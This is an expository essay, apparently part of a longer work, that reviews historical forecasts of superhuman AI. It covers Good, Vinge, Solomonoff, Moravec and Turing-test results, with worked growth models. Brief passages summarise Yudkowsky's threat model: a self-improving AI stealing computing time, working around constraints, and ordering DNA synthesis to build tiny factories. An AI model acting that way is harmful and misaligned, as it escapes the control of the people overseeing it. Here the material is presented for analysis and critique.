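In 1962 Good gave a single year and a price. His argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* began with evolution. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those years were in human form. He inferred that most of the difficulty lies in reaching the intelligence of a small lizard. An engineer who had got that far could probably reach a human baby's level at many times the cost, and a baby Newton's for a small percentage more. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one, and science would advance explosively.

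Good guessed 1978 for "when all this will come to pass". Muehlhauser records his cost estimate as 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, which is about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Good based the estimate on a cortex of ten billion neurons. He thought it might be too high because electronic parts would be much faster than neurons.

Good's forecast failed, and his reasoning from evolution was also weak, because how long evolution took to produce an ability is a poor measure of how hard it is to engineer. Machines did not pass through his stages in order. They played master-level chess and helped prove famous theorems while LeCun could still complain that they couldn't drive a car under all conditions, even though moving around in the world is much closer to what a lizard does than chess is.

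Good thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling, but he also described what might happen if it did. People would have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information. These machines would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. Many users of early-2020s language models would have recognised this description.

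### Before 2001, and then about 1994

In the 1965 article, Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He amended the article in May 1964, so his forecast covered about 37 years, to the end of 2000.

He had also become less sure about the money. He thought that simulating all the neurons of a brain, at ten dollars per neuron, might cost $100 billion, 200 times his central estimate from 1962. He doubted that anyone would provide more than about £100 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise "without first building the machine". He hoped that people and computers working closely together would achieve enough by about 1980 to attract larger grants. He was sure that large computers would run at a billion pulses a second by then. The first personal-computer chips to reach that speed went on sale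 in 2000.

This forecast also failed, but Good's wording makes it the least embarrassing of the four. Most readers would take "more probable than not" to mean something nearer 55% than 90%. The squared-error score for the miss, where lower is better, is 0.30 at 55% and 0.81 at 90%.

Good returned to the subject in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970). According to the abstract, he divided computers into thirteen generations, five of which had not yet arrived, and expected an ultraintelligent machine "within a few decades". He also suggested founding an association to deal with the dangers. Muehlhauser found a more exact date in the text, "c. 1994 ± 10", but no such machine had been built by 2004, the end of that range.

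| Year of forecast | Target | Central date | Range | Years ahead | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | 1979 | 1972 to 1989 | 20 | Failed on Good's meaning of "really useful"; met late on a looser one |
| 1962 | An intelligence explosion | 1978 | None given | 16 | Failed |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | None given | By the end of 2000, more probable than not | Up to 35 | Failed |
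| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1994 | 1984 to 2004 | 24 | Failed |

Between 1962 and 1970, Good's central date moved from 1978 to 1994, so the expected wait grew from 16 years to 24. The 1965 forecast doesn't show when he changed his mind, because either date is consistent with calling the machine more probable than not by 2000. His four failed forecasts are not four separate pieces of evidence, since he based them all on much the same argument and much the same comparison with the brain.

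None of this refutes Good's argument. If someone first builds an ultraintelligent machine in 2060, his dates will have been far too early, but the machine might still set off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, who defends the argument, lists the date of an intelligence explosion among the things people would like to know but probably can't.

### When improvement levels off and when it runs away

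Whether an explosion follows depends on how much each generation of machines improves on the last. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 on some scale and designs a successor with an ability of 110, a gain of 10 points. Suppose also that each later gain is r times the one before it.

If r is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. They add up to 10 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 20 points, so ability never passes 120 however many generations follow. If r is 1, every generation adds another 10 points, so ability rises at a steady rate without limit. If r is 1.2, the gains are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, so ability rises faster with each generation.

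| Generations after the first machine | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 120 | 122 |
| 5 | 119 | 150 | 174 |
| 10 | 120 | 200 | 360 |
| 20 | 120 | 300 | 1,967 |

The three cases look the same after one generation and similar after two, so an observer who saw only the first improvements could not tell which case applied. Good's premises establish only that the first gain is more than zero. An explosion also requires r to stay above 1, which the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not guarantee.

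But even if r is below 1, machines could leave human intelligence far behind without any runaway. If r is 0.95, the gains add up to 10 ÷ 0.05, or 200 points, and ability levels off at 300. In practice r would probably change. It could stay above 1 while there were easy improvements to find, then drop once the machines had used them up.

The table counts generations, so the time in years depends on how long each generation takes. At r = 1.2, ability reaches 360 in ten months if each generation takes a month, and in 50 years if each takes five years. Good expected "giant strides every month" in fields such as medicine, so he assumed short generations as well as growing gains. If each generation also took a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, ability could become infinite at a finite date, a possibility associated with Vernor Vinge's singularity.

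Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to explain why timing matters. On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started a chain reaction in a pile of uranium and graphite. Each neutron led, on average, to 1.0006 new ones, a factor that physicists call k. At that value the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,156 rounds. A small share of the neutrons came out late, from the breakdown of fission products, and this slowed the average round so much that doubling took two minutes. If all the neutrons had come out at once with the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this in advance and could control the reaction. Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands intelligence well enough to do a similar calculation for self-improving machines.

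### Chalmers's version and the missing number

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument in 2010 with three levels of machine. He called human-level machine intelligence "AI", a machine more intelligent than any person "AI+", and a machine as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse "AI++". He argued that people will build AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each step will happen only if nothing prevents it, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the machines. He allowed centuries for AI to arrive and decades for each later step, so his version is much harder to refute by waiting than Good's dates were.

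The division also makes it easier to see which step a critic rejects. Someone who thinks machines can never match people rejects the claim that there will be AI, while someone who accepts human-level machines but expects progress to stall soon afterwards rejects a later step. Good had combined AI and AI+ in a single assumption, that an ultraintelligent machine exists.

Chalmers relies on his "proportionality thesis" to get from AI+ to AI++. In the 2012 wording that Yudkowsky quotes, an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields "an increase of δ in the intelligence of systems that these systems can design". If δ is a number of points, r equals 1 and intelligence climbs steadily. If δ is a percentage, improvement keeps accelerating. For example, gains of 10% take ability from 100 to 110 and then 121, so the gains in points are 10 and 11, and r is 1.1.

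The same description can therefore fit either steady progress or an explosion, depending on how one measures intelligence, and there is no agreed unit for intelligence above the human level. A claim about r is more meaningful if it refers to something measurable, such as the time a system takes to finish a given research project.

Yudkowsky calls the unknown quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligent an AI becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He borrows k from the reactor to describe three possible outcomes. With k below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle", and life goes on much as before. With k slightly above 1 there is an "intelligence combustion", in which machines gradually take over more of the work and the world economy grows faster. He attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy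 would take between a month and a year to double. With k well above 1, and little delay before each gain feeds into the next, one system quickly pulls far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky defends this last outcome, though he presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

### Diminishing returns

The argument that an intelligence explosion would fizzle starts from the fact that each further step in searching for the solution to a hard problem can multiply the work required, as Simon and Newell's programs showed. If every equal improvement takes ten times as much work as the last, then 1,000 units of work yield only three units of improvement. If the machine adds those three units to its working capacity, its 1,003 units yield 3.0013 units of improvement. Another round yields 3.0013 again, to four decimal places. Reinvestment therefore achieves almost nothing, and a million machines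 as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only a little more than one.

Yudkowsky replies by pointing to human evolution. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, each advance in our ancestors' brains should have taken far longer than the last. But the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the earlier step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He adds that people became vastly more productive through farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. A machine that could do both should improve faster than human societies have.

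He admits that his summary of the evolutionary evidence is "incredibly oversimplified". Even a fuller version would cover only the range up to the human level, and the dispute is about what happens above it. Good had raised the same worry in a 1962 note, suggesting that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, much as a company can grow too large. He thought it more likely that human brains had stopped growing for reasons that wouldn't affect a machine. For example, a much larger head would make a person top-heavy. This reasonably explains why people aren't cleverer, but it doesn't show that larger machines would keep improving at the same rate.

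The record of economic growth supports the middle outcome. Yudkowsky describes, without accepting it, the argument that a world full of clever people who reinvest their discoveries has grown roughly exponentially for decades, which suggests a k only slightly above 1. But those people all had much the same brains throughout. An economy in which the researchers themselves improve might behave differently, and no such economy has existed.

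### Limited computing power

A machine may be able to design a better version of itself but lack the hardware to run it. New chips require factories, which take years to build, so improvement would have to wait for construction workers and suppliers. In the reactor example, this is like most of the neutrons arriving late.

Yudkowsky answers that an AI could make large gains before it needed new factories, by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing time on existing computers. He also warns that an AI, unlike uranium in a reactor, would look for ways around whatever was slowing it down. His argument is a good reply to the claim that a shortage of chips would prevent the first few improvements. It is less convincing for a long series of improvements, because software can become only so efficient on a given machine and there is only so much hardware to buy or steal.

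AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found the new way to multiply matrices, is a small, measured example of the feedback Good described. DeepMind reported in 2025 that the system had sped up one important calculation in the training of Gemini, the company's language model, by 23%. AlphaEvolve itself ran on Gemini, so an AI system had helped to improve the process that produced it, using the same hardware. But the calculation was only one part of training, and total training time fell by just 1%. If each generation saved another 1%, halving the training time would take 69 generations. People had also chosen the problem and set up the test that candidate programs had to pass. The gain was far too small, and depended too much on people, to count as the start of an explosion.

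### Slow experiments

Faster thinking does not speed up processes in the outside world, such as experiments. Suppose that a new generation of AI takes ten months to develop, eight for thinking and programming and two for running experiments. If machines do the thinking and programming 100 times as fast, those eight months shrink to about two and a half days. The experiments still take two months, so the whole process is only 4.8 times as fast. Even if thinking and programming took no time at all, it would be only five times as fast.

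Good expected the designers of the first machine to rely on experiments and proceed by trial and error. An associate editor of the volume that contained Good's 1962 essay went further in a closing note. He wrote that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them, and that human scientists might have the advantage of clues from experiences that nobody could translate into machine language. His example, psychical research, is a poor one, but the point applies to any science that depends on slow observation.

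The usual reply is that a better scientist needs fewer experiments, because it chooses more informative ones and calculates what others would have to measure. In Yudkowsky's scenario the AI learns to predict the shapes of proteins, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that can make the molecules within 72 hours, and uses the products to build tiny factories. The protein prediction has since been partly achieved, by a specialised program rather than a general intelligence. By 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the structures of many proteins accurately, which saved biologists a great deal of laboratory work, but they still had to find out by experiment what most proteins do in a living cell.

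Slow experiments limit how quickly one generation can follow another, but diminishing returns determine whether the gains grow or shrink, so an explosion could still happen despite the delay. With r at 1.2, ten generations raise ability from 100 to 360. At ten months per generation, this takes more than eight years. If the thinking is sped up but each generation still needs two months of experiments, it takes 21 months.

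## Vinge's singularity and the mathematics of growth without limit

If each generation of Good's self-improving machines took half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into a finite time, and the growth law would determine the date when their number became infinite. Mathematicians call a point where a quantity becomes infinite a singularity. Vernor Vinge, who popularized the word in discussions of AI, used it in a different sense and arrived at his dates by another method.

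### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by Stanislaw Ulam (1958) of his friend, a mathematician who had worked on the theory of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. Both seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before.

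Ulam did not mention intelligent machines or a date, and it is unclear whether he or von Neumann chose the word "singularity". A function near an essential singularity comes as close as you like to every possible value, which makes it a good image for unpredictability, though the two men may not have meant the word so exactly. The remark is too vague to judge as a forecast. Ulam added that von Neumann had predicted the events leading to the Second World War remarkably well, but had then wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once.

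Vinge said in a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short piece in the magazine *Omni* that he called, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his "first in-print fling" at the subject. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. This was already a problem for science-fiction writers like him, because he thought a realistic story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back.

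Vinge quoted Ulam's recollection in his 1993 essay, but thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind. For Vinge, the future becomes unknowable because something cleverer than people starts to direct it.

### How a growth law can produce a date

In ordinary exponential growth, a quantity grows at a rate proportional to its size. In the simplest case, dx/dt = x, the rate equals the quantity itself. The quantity then doubles every 0.69 units of time, however large it gets, and remains finite at all times.

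Suppose instead that x grows at a rate equal to its square, so that dx/dt = x². A quantity of 10 now grows 100 times as fast as a quantity of 1. The equation is easiest to solve using 1/x, which changes at the rate −(1/x²) × dx/dt. This is always −1, because dx/dt is x². If x starts at 1, then 1/x = 1 − t, so x = 1/(1 − t). At t = 1 the denominator reaches zero and x becomes infinite.

| Time | x if dx/dt = x | x if dx/dt = x² |
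|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2.72 | Infinite |

With the squared law, the first doubling takes 0.5 units of time, the next 0.25 and the one after that 0.125. All the doublings together take exactly 1 unit. The time at which the quantity becomes infinite depends on its starting size. If it starts at 2, that time is t = 0.5.

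Early on, the two curves are almost impossible to tell apart, so a forecaster with slightly inaccurate data can easily choose the wrong one. Since nothing people can count ever becomes infinite, the law must stop holding before the date it gives, but the calculation doesn't show what will change the growth.

### Doomsday on a Friday

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, applied such a law to the number of people in the world. Students of animal populations usually assumed that crowding slows growth. The three argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming the hazards of nature. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, N:

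dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for the constants that fitted best. The best value of k was 0.99, which makes the exponent 2.01, so the law is almost exactly the squared one. With t as the calendar year, its solution is:

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The population becomes infinite when t reaches 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026. The curve typically differed from the estimates by only about 7%. The three worked out that Charlemagne could have used the same method to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin of error at five and a half years either way.

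About 8.3 billion people were alive on that day. The table compares the curve with United Nations estimates, the last of which is a projection.

| Date | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Mid-1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Mid-2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Mid-2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| Mid-2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 |

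For decades the forecast looked too cautious. Stuart Umpleby's list of replies to the forecast and checks on it includes a 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms found in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway to the date.

The curve failed because it requires the growth rate to keep rising, from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. The real rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then fell, mainly because couples had fewer children. Scott Alexander's essay *1960* (2019) treats this slowdown as the moment when the feedback between population and technology broke. The population stayed close to the curve for another 30 years only because it had started above the curve and because the curve did not require 2% growth until about 1977. The good match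 in the 1980s was therefore not evidence that the law still held.

*End of the world in 2026?*, which includes an adjustable version of the curve, attributes the failed prediction to the model's lack of any limit on resources. This is a fair criticism of the equation, but shortages were not the main reason birth rates fell. A more damaging point from the same source is that a curve with k at 1.17 and a doomsday around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well. The margin of five and a half years therefore greatly understated how uncertain the date was, even for someone who accepted this type of curve.

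The three predicted population, not machine intelligence, and only on the condition that growth continued as it had for two thousand years. It didn't, so strictly the forecast no longer applied. But the condition nearly repeats the prediction, so the forecast could hardly be wrong. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* (1960), von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and used the equation to get attention. He and his colleagues wanted families to have just over two children on average, which is roughly the world average now.

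### Solomonoff's growing community of scientists

Ray Solomonoff applied the same kind of feedback to AI research. He had attended the Dartmouth workshop in 1956 and later invented algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of prediction, as Grace Solomonoff recounts in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026). In his model, the additional scientists are manufactured machines rather than people.

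Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, identified the lack of a general theory of problem-solving as the main bottleneck. He thought developing one could take anywhere from one to 50 years, and much more probably two to 25. Within another five or ten years, machines might be able to improve themselves and learn from almost any English text. A few years after that, a machine would solve problems about as well as a person in fields such as mathematics and science. Building enough copies to match all the world's computer scientists would take about ten more years.

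He then asked how fast things would move once machines could do computer science. He used two equations:

- dc/dt = Rx. Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with today's human community counted as 1. R is yearly spending on machines, and x is how much computing a dollar buys.
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac. The percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of 1 would halve the cost every four years.

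More machines make computing cheaper, so the same money buys more machines. Combining the equations gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. The c² term makes the community infinite at a finite time for any positive amount of spending. If each year's spending would buy the machine equivalent of a tenth of the human community at the starting price (R = 0.1), the community becomes infinite in about 11 years. It takes about four and a half years with ten times the spending (R = 1), and about 21 and a half with a tenth of the original spending (R = 0.01).

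Most of the growth comes at the very end, so an observer would see a fairly ordinary expansion for most of the period. With R at 0.1, the community is only 1.9 times its original size after five years and about 12 times after ten. It reaches 100 times about six weeks before its size becomes infinite.

To put dates on this, Solomonoff guessed that in 1985 hardware as powerful as a human brain cost $10 million. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost $100 billion. At the existing rate of progress, the price would fall a thousandfold in 40 years, to $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would, at the 2025 price, add machines equal to a tenth of the community each year, so the infinite point would come in about 2036. That date has not yet arrived. The prediction also assumes that the general theory and the human-level machine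 arrive in time, which they would not if the theory took the full 50 years.

Solomonoff wrote that in science an infinity usually means the equations have broken down, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. He saw that the weak point was the assumption that the cost of computing would fall forever. Past falls had depended on a series of new inventions, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He admitted that for future inventions "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

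His equation for the cost of computing has another problem. If progress is proportional to the number of computer scientists, it should have sped up enormously between the 1950s, when there were very few, and 1985, when he counted several thousand. Yet he treated a halving of the cost every four years as the normal rate. If more scientists merely keep progress steady, because each improvement is harder to find than the last, the squared term disappears and the equation no longer produces the date.

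In an afterthought, Solomonoff said that his price for a brain's worth of hardware might be three to ten times too low. On his trend, that would delay the starting point by 6 to 13 years. But he thought he might also have overestimated, by at least the same factor, the hardware needed to match the scientists, since the parts of one big machine can share ideas far better than people can.

Like Solomonoff, Alexander thinks AI could restart the feedback that slowing population growth interrupted, if it lets money buy researchers directly.

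### Four routes and one hardware trend

Vinge presented his best-known forecast in March 1993 at a symposium on technology for exploring space over the next thousand years, as NASA's *Vision 21* (1993) records. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described four ways in which superhuman intelligence might appear:

- People develop computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than any person.
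- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman intelligence.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge thought that improving people with computers was probably easier than building an intelligent machine from nothing, because people already had evolution's solutions to the hardest problems. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. This makes his prediction harder to check, since a generous judge might say that people with computers had been superhuman for years. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) later gave a stricter definition, which required creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension".

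Vinge wrote that three of the four routes depended largely on better computer hardware, and in 2003 he added that the fourth, biology, did too, indirectly. If hardware stopped improving, all four could fail together. Having four routes therefore raises the chance of success less than it would if they were independent. Four independent routes with a 30% chance each would give a 76% chance that at least one would work.

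Vinge noted that computer hardware had improved along an "amazingly steady curve" for decades, and he based his date "largely on this trend". He did not publish a calculation. The closest his essay comes is citing Hans Moravec's estimate that computers were 10 to 40 years from matching the brain's raw power, which most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with. Counted from 1992, the estimate gives 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030.

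The match is a little closer than it should be, because Vinge also expected the software to be difficult, with "lots of false starts". He thought self-aware machines would probably not appear until hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware only matched the brain in 2032, a limit of 2030 would be too early.

Self-improvement entered the argument only after that point. Like Good, Vinge expected superhuman minds to create still better ones, in less and less time. He compared this to the rise of humanity. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, but people can try out ideas in their heads thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left other animals. He called this an "exponential runaway" and did not claim that any quantity would become infinite. In *Talk for Accelerating Change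 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) again assumed only that computing would keep improving exponentially for a few more decades. Replacing his exponential curve with a squared one would not explain his dates, because they are for the arrival of the first superhuman mind, before the runaway begins.

### What Vinge thought could prevent it

Vinge took the possibility of failure more seriously than many people who quote him. His 1993 essay mentions Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against machine minds. It also reports that a minority at the 1992 workshop believed each nerve cell does far more computing than most people think, so the computers of the day might be ten billion times too weak. Another minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. If computing power doubled every 18 months, the more hopeful group would expect computers to match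 the brain in 2007, and the other group in 2042.

Vinge expected that if the pessimists were right, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design of increasingly complex chips. Computers would be very powerful, but none would "wake up". He thought this might seem like a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress.

In notes from 2003, printed in *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2013) wrote that he had left out the best objection ten years earlier. People might have enough raw computing power and still be unable to organise it. He offered a half-joking law that software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Exponential progress in hardware would then produce only steady, modest progress in what computers can do. Critics of Good's explosion expect the same diminishing returns.

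This objection is much stronger than the one about chips, because it could be true even if the hardware trend continued perfectly. Vinge suggested watching how well people managed large software projects and how well they applied ideas from biology to networks of many processors. The language models of the 2020s are neural networks, which makes them an example of the biological approach. Their success is good evidence against the bleakest version of his law, but not evidence that they will become superhuman.

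Vinge did not think governments could prevent the singularity. He argued that each advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that banned it would only ensure that someone else achieved it first. This assumes that rivals cannot agree on a ban or check that others are keeping to it, an assumption Vinge did not examine.

### The limit of 2023 and the limit of 2030

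In the abstract of the 1993 essay, Vinge wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." The thirty years ended in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, which was well below even the human level on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale. Nobody then knew how to make a superhuman mind, so the forecast failed if "means" includes the necessary knowledge. If it includes only the hardware, nobody can grade the forecast without knowing how much hardware such a mind needs.

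In the body of the essay, Vinge went further and said that the creation itself would happen within thirty years. But he noted the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years. To avoid the ambiguity of a relative date, he gave calendar years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." No superhuman intelligence appeared before 2005, and the later limit runs until the end of 2030. Elon Musk's claim in November 2026 that superintelligence had arrived is in dispute. If people came to accept it, its arrival would fall within Vinge's range but after the thirty-year limit in his abstract.

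Vinge kept to these dates for at least 17 years. He told an interviewer in 1997 that his estimates had not changed, though Max More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* prints the early limit as 2004. He added that he considered the event one of the more plausible possibilities, not a certainty. In his 2003 notes he still found the range reasonable. In notes for a talk in July 2010, Vinge (2010) called the singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome for the relatively near future" and kept the same schedule. The word "non-catastrophic" means that a nuclear war or similar disaster would excuse a miss.

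He was right not to change the dates in 2010, but the same confidence would be harder to justify now. Suppose "surprised" meant that he gave a 90% chance to the years 2005 to 2030, spread evenly, and a 10% chance to later or never. The chance of success by 2030 would have fallen only to 87% if nothing had happened by the end of 2010, but to 58% if nothing had happened by the end of 2026. This calculation accounts only for the passing of time, and recent rapid progress in AI could reasonably raise the 58% figure. Vinge died on 20 March 2024, aged 79, according to Locus' *Vernor Vinge (1944-2024)* (2024).

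## Forecasts from computer power compared with the brain

Vinge's dates fit closely with Hans Moravec's estimate of when computers would match the brain's raw power. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the best-known user of a method that goes back to Turing. It has three steps:

1. Estimate how much the human brain can store or compute.
2. Project when a computer with that capacity will be cheap enough for somebody to buy.
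3. Assume that the right software will exist by then, or soon afterwards.

Simon's and Good's dates were not based on calculations. A forecaster who compares computers with the brain can state a capacity and a price trend, and anyone can later check the trend against the computers on sale. The third step is not supported by a trend, and most of the debate about the method has concerned that step.

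### Turing's billion digits

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) noted that estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10^10 to 10^15 bits. He favoured the low end and thought that only a very small fraction was used for the higher types of thinking. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 bits to play the imitation game well, at least against a blind man. That is 125 megabytes, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He thought computers were already fast enough, because their parts worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells.

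Turing therefore thought the problem was "mainly one of programming". He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". The arithmetic is right, since 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50 comes to about 1.1 billion digits. But 120 people could write as much in 25 years, so the calculation doesn't explain why he expected success in fifty. He preferred a quicker method, programming something like a child's mind and then teaching it. He admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his views.

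In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with 10^9 bits of storage to play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questions. He also believed that by the end of the century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". As far as one can measure general opinion, this second forecast failed, because anyone who seriously said in 2000 that machines think could still expect disagreement.

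The storage part of the first forecast came true early. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that supercomputers had a billion bytes of memory by 1990, eight times Turing's figure. By about 2000 an ordinary home computer had enough. But Turing's figure now looks much too low for playing the imitation game well. Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the models that have since done well at it, contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 6.5 trillion bits at 16 bits each. That is about 6,500 times Turing's figure, though still well within his range for the storage capacity of the whole brain.

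By 2000, no program played the imitation game as well as Turing had predicted. In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled a third of the judges at an event in London, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* rejects the claim. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's 70% was a prediction, not the pass mark. To pass, a machine had to fool the interrogator as often as a man pretending to be a woman would in the parlour game on which Turing based the test. The prediction required less than a pass, so on a generous reading Goostman met it 14 years late.

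### The test results of 2023 to 2026

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) provides much better evidence. In a public online test, the best version of GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. But each judge talked to only one partner at a time, which is easier for the machine.

Jones and Bergen (2026, first released in 2025), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used Turing's harder version of the test. A judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates and 158 paid volunteers recruited online. Each played eight rounds, half as the judge. The researchers told every language model to convince the judge that it was human, and gave some the persona of an introverted young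 person who used slang and knew internet culture. They also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could spot a weak opponent.

| Machine | Undergraduates chose it as the human | Online volunteers chose it as the human | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without | 26% | 47% | 38% |
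| GPT-4.5 without | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Turing's forecast requires judges to be wrong at least 30% of the time. Both models easily met this threshold when given a persona. Without one, they met it with the online volunteers but fell just short with the undergraduates. The forecast therefore came true about 25 years late, though this conclusion depends on who counts as an average interrogator and what instructions the machine receives.

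Later tests support the same conclusion. Jones and Bergen ran a replication with 15-minute conversations and GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models passed as human at that length too. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass in Finnish, although judges had been expected to do better in Finnish than in English. It also notes that some other versions of the test have given different results.

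Success at the game has proved poor evidence of human-level machine intelligence. Judges made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. ELIZA did slightly better than GPT-4o, a far more capable program. Bergen told UC San Diego that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

Turing expected machines to take much longer to pass a thorough test. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, he said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with what the mathematician Max Newman called "no questions barred", according to IEEE Spectrum. The script survives as *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). The forecast fails if a machine succeeds before 2052. Jones and Bergen let their judges ask whatever they liked, and the machines often won, which suggests that Turing was too cautious.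 But 15 minutes with an untrained judge is hardly a thorough test. The two-hour interviews in Kurzweil's bet with Kapor would be a much better check.

### From the retina to the brain

Turing compared storage, while Moravec compared processing speed. He based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it fairly well and programmers had written robot-vision software that did a similar job. The version in his 1998 article runs as follows:

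- The retina sends signals to the brain along a million fibres, each of which reports edges or movement in one patch of the image.
- It handles about ten images a second, so it makes ten million detections a second.
- A robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
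- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 trillion instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS.

The last step is the most doubtful. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec scaled up the same retina figure by the number of neurons and got ten trillion for the whole brain. He explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) that he switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The neuron counts in the 1998 article, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would have given one trillion, a hundredth of the estimate based on volume.

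He also assumed that the rest of the brain computes about as much for its size as the retina does, and that a program can imitate the function of groups of about a thousand neurons without simulating each cell. His estimate works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he conceded was probably too few to simulate one.

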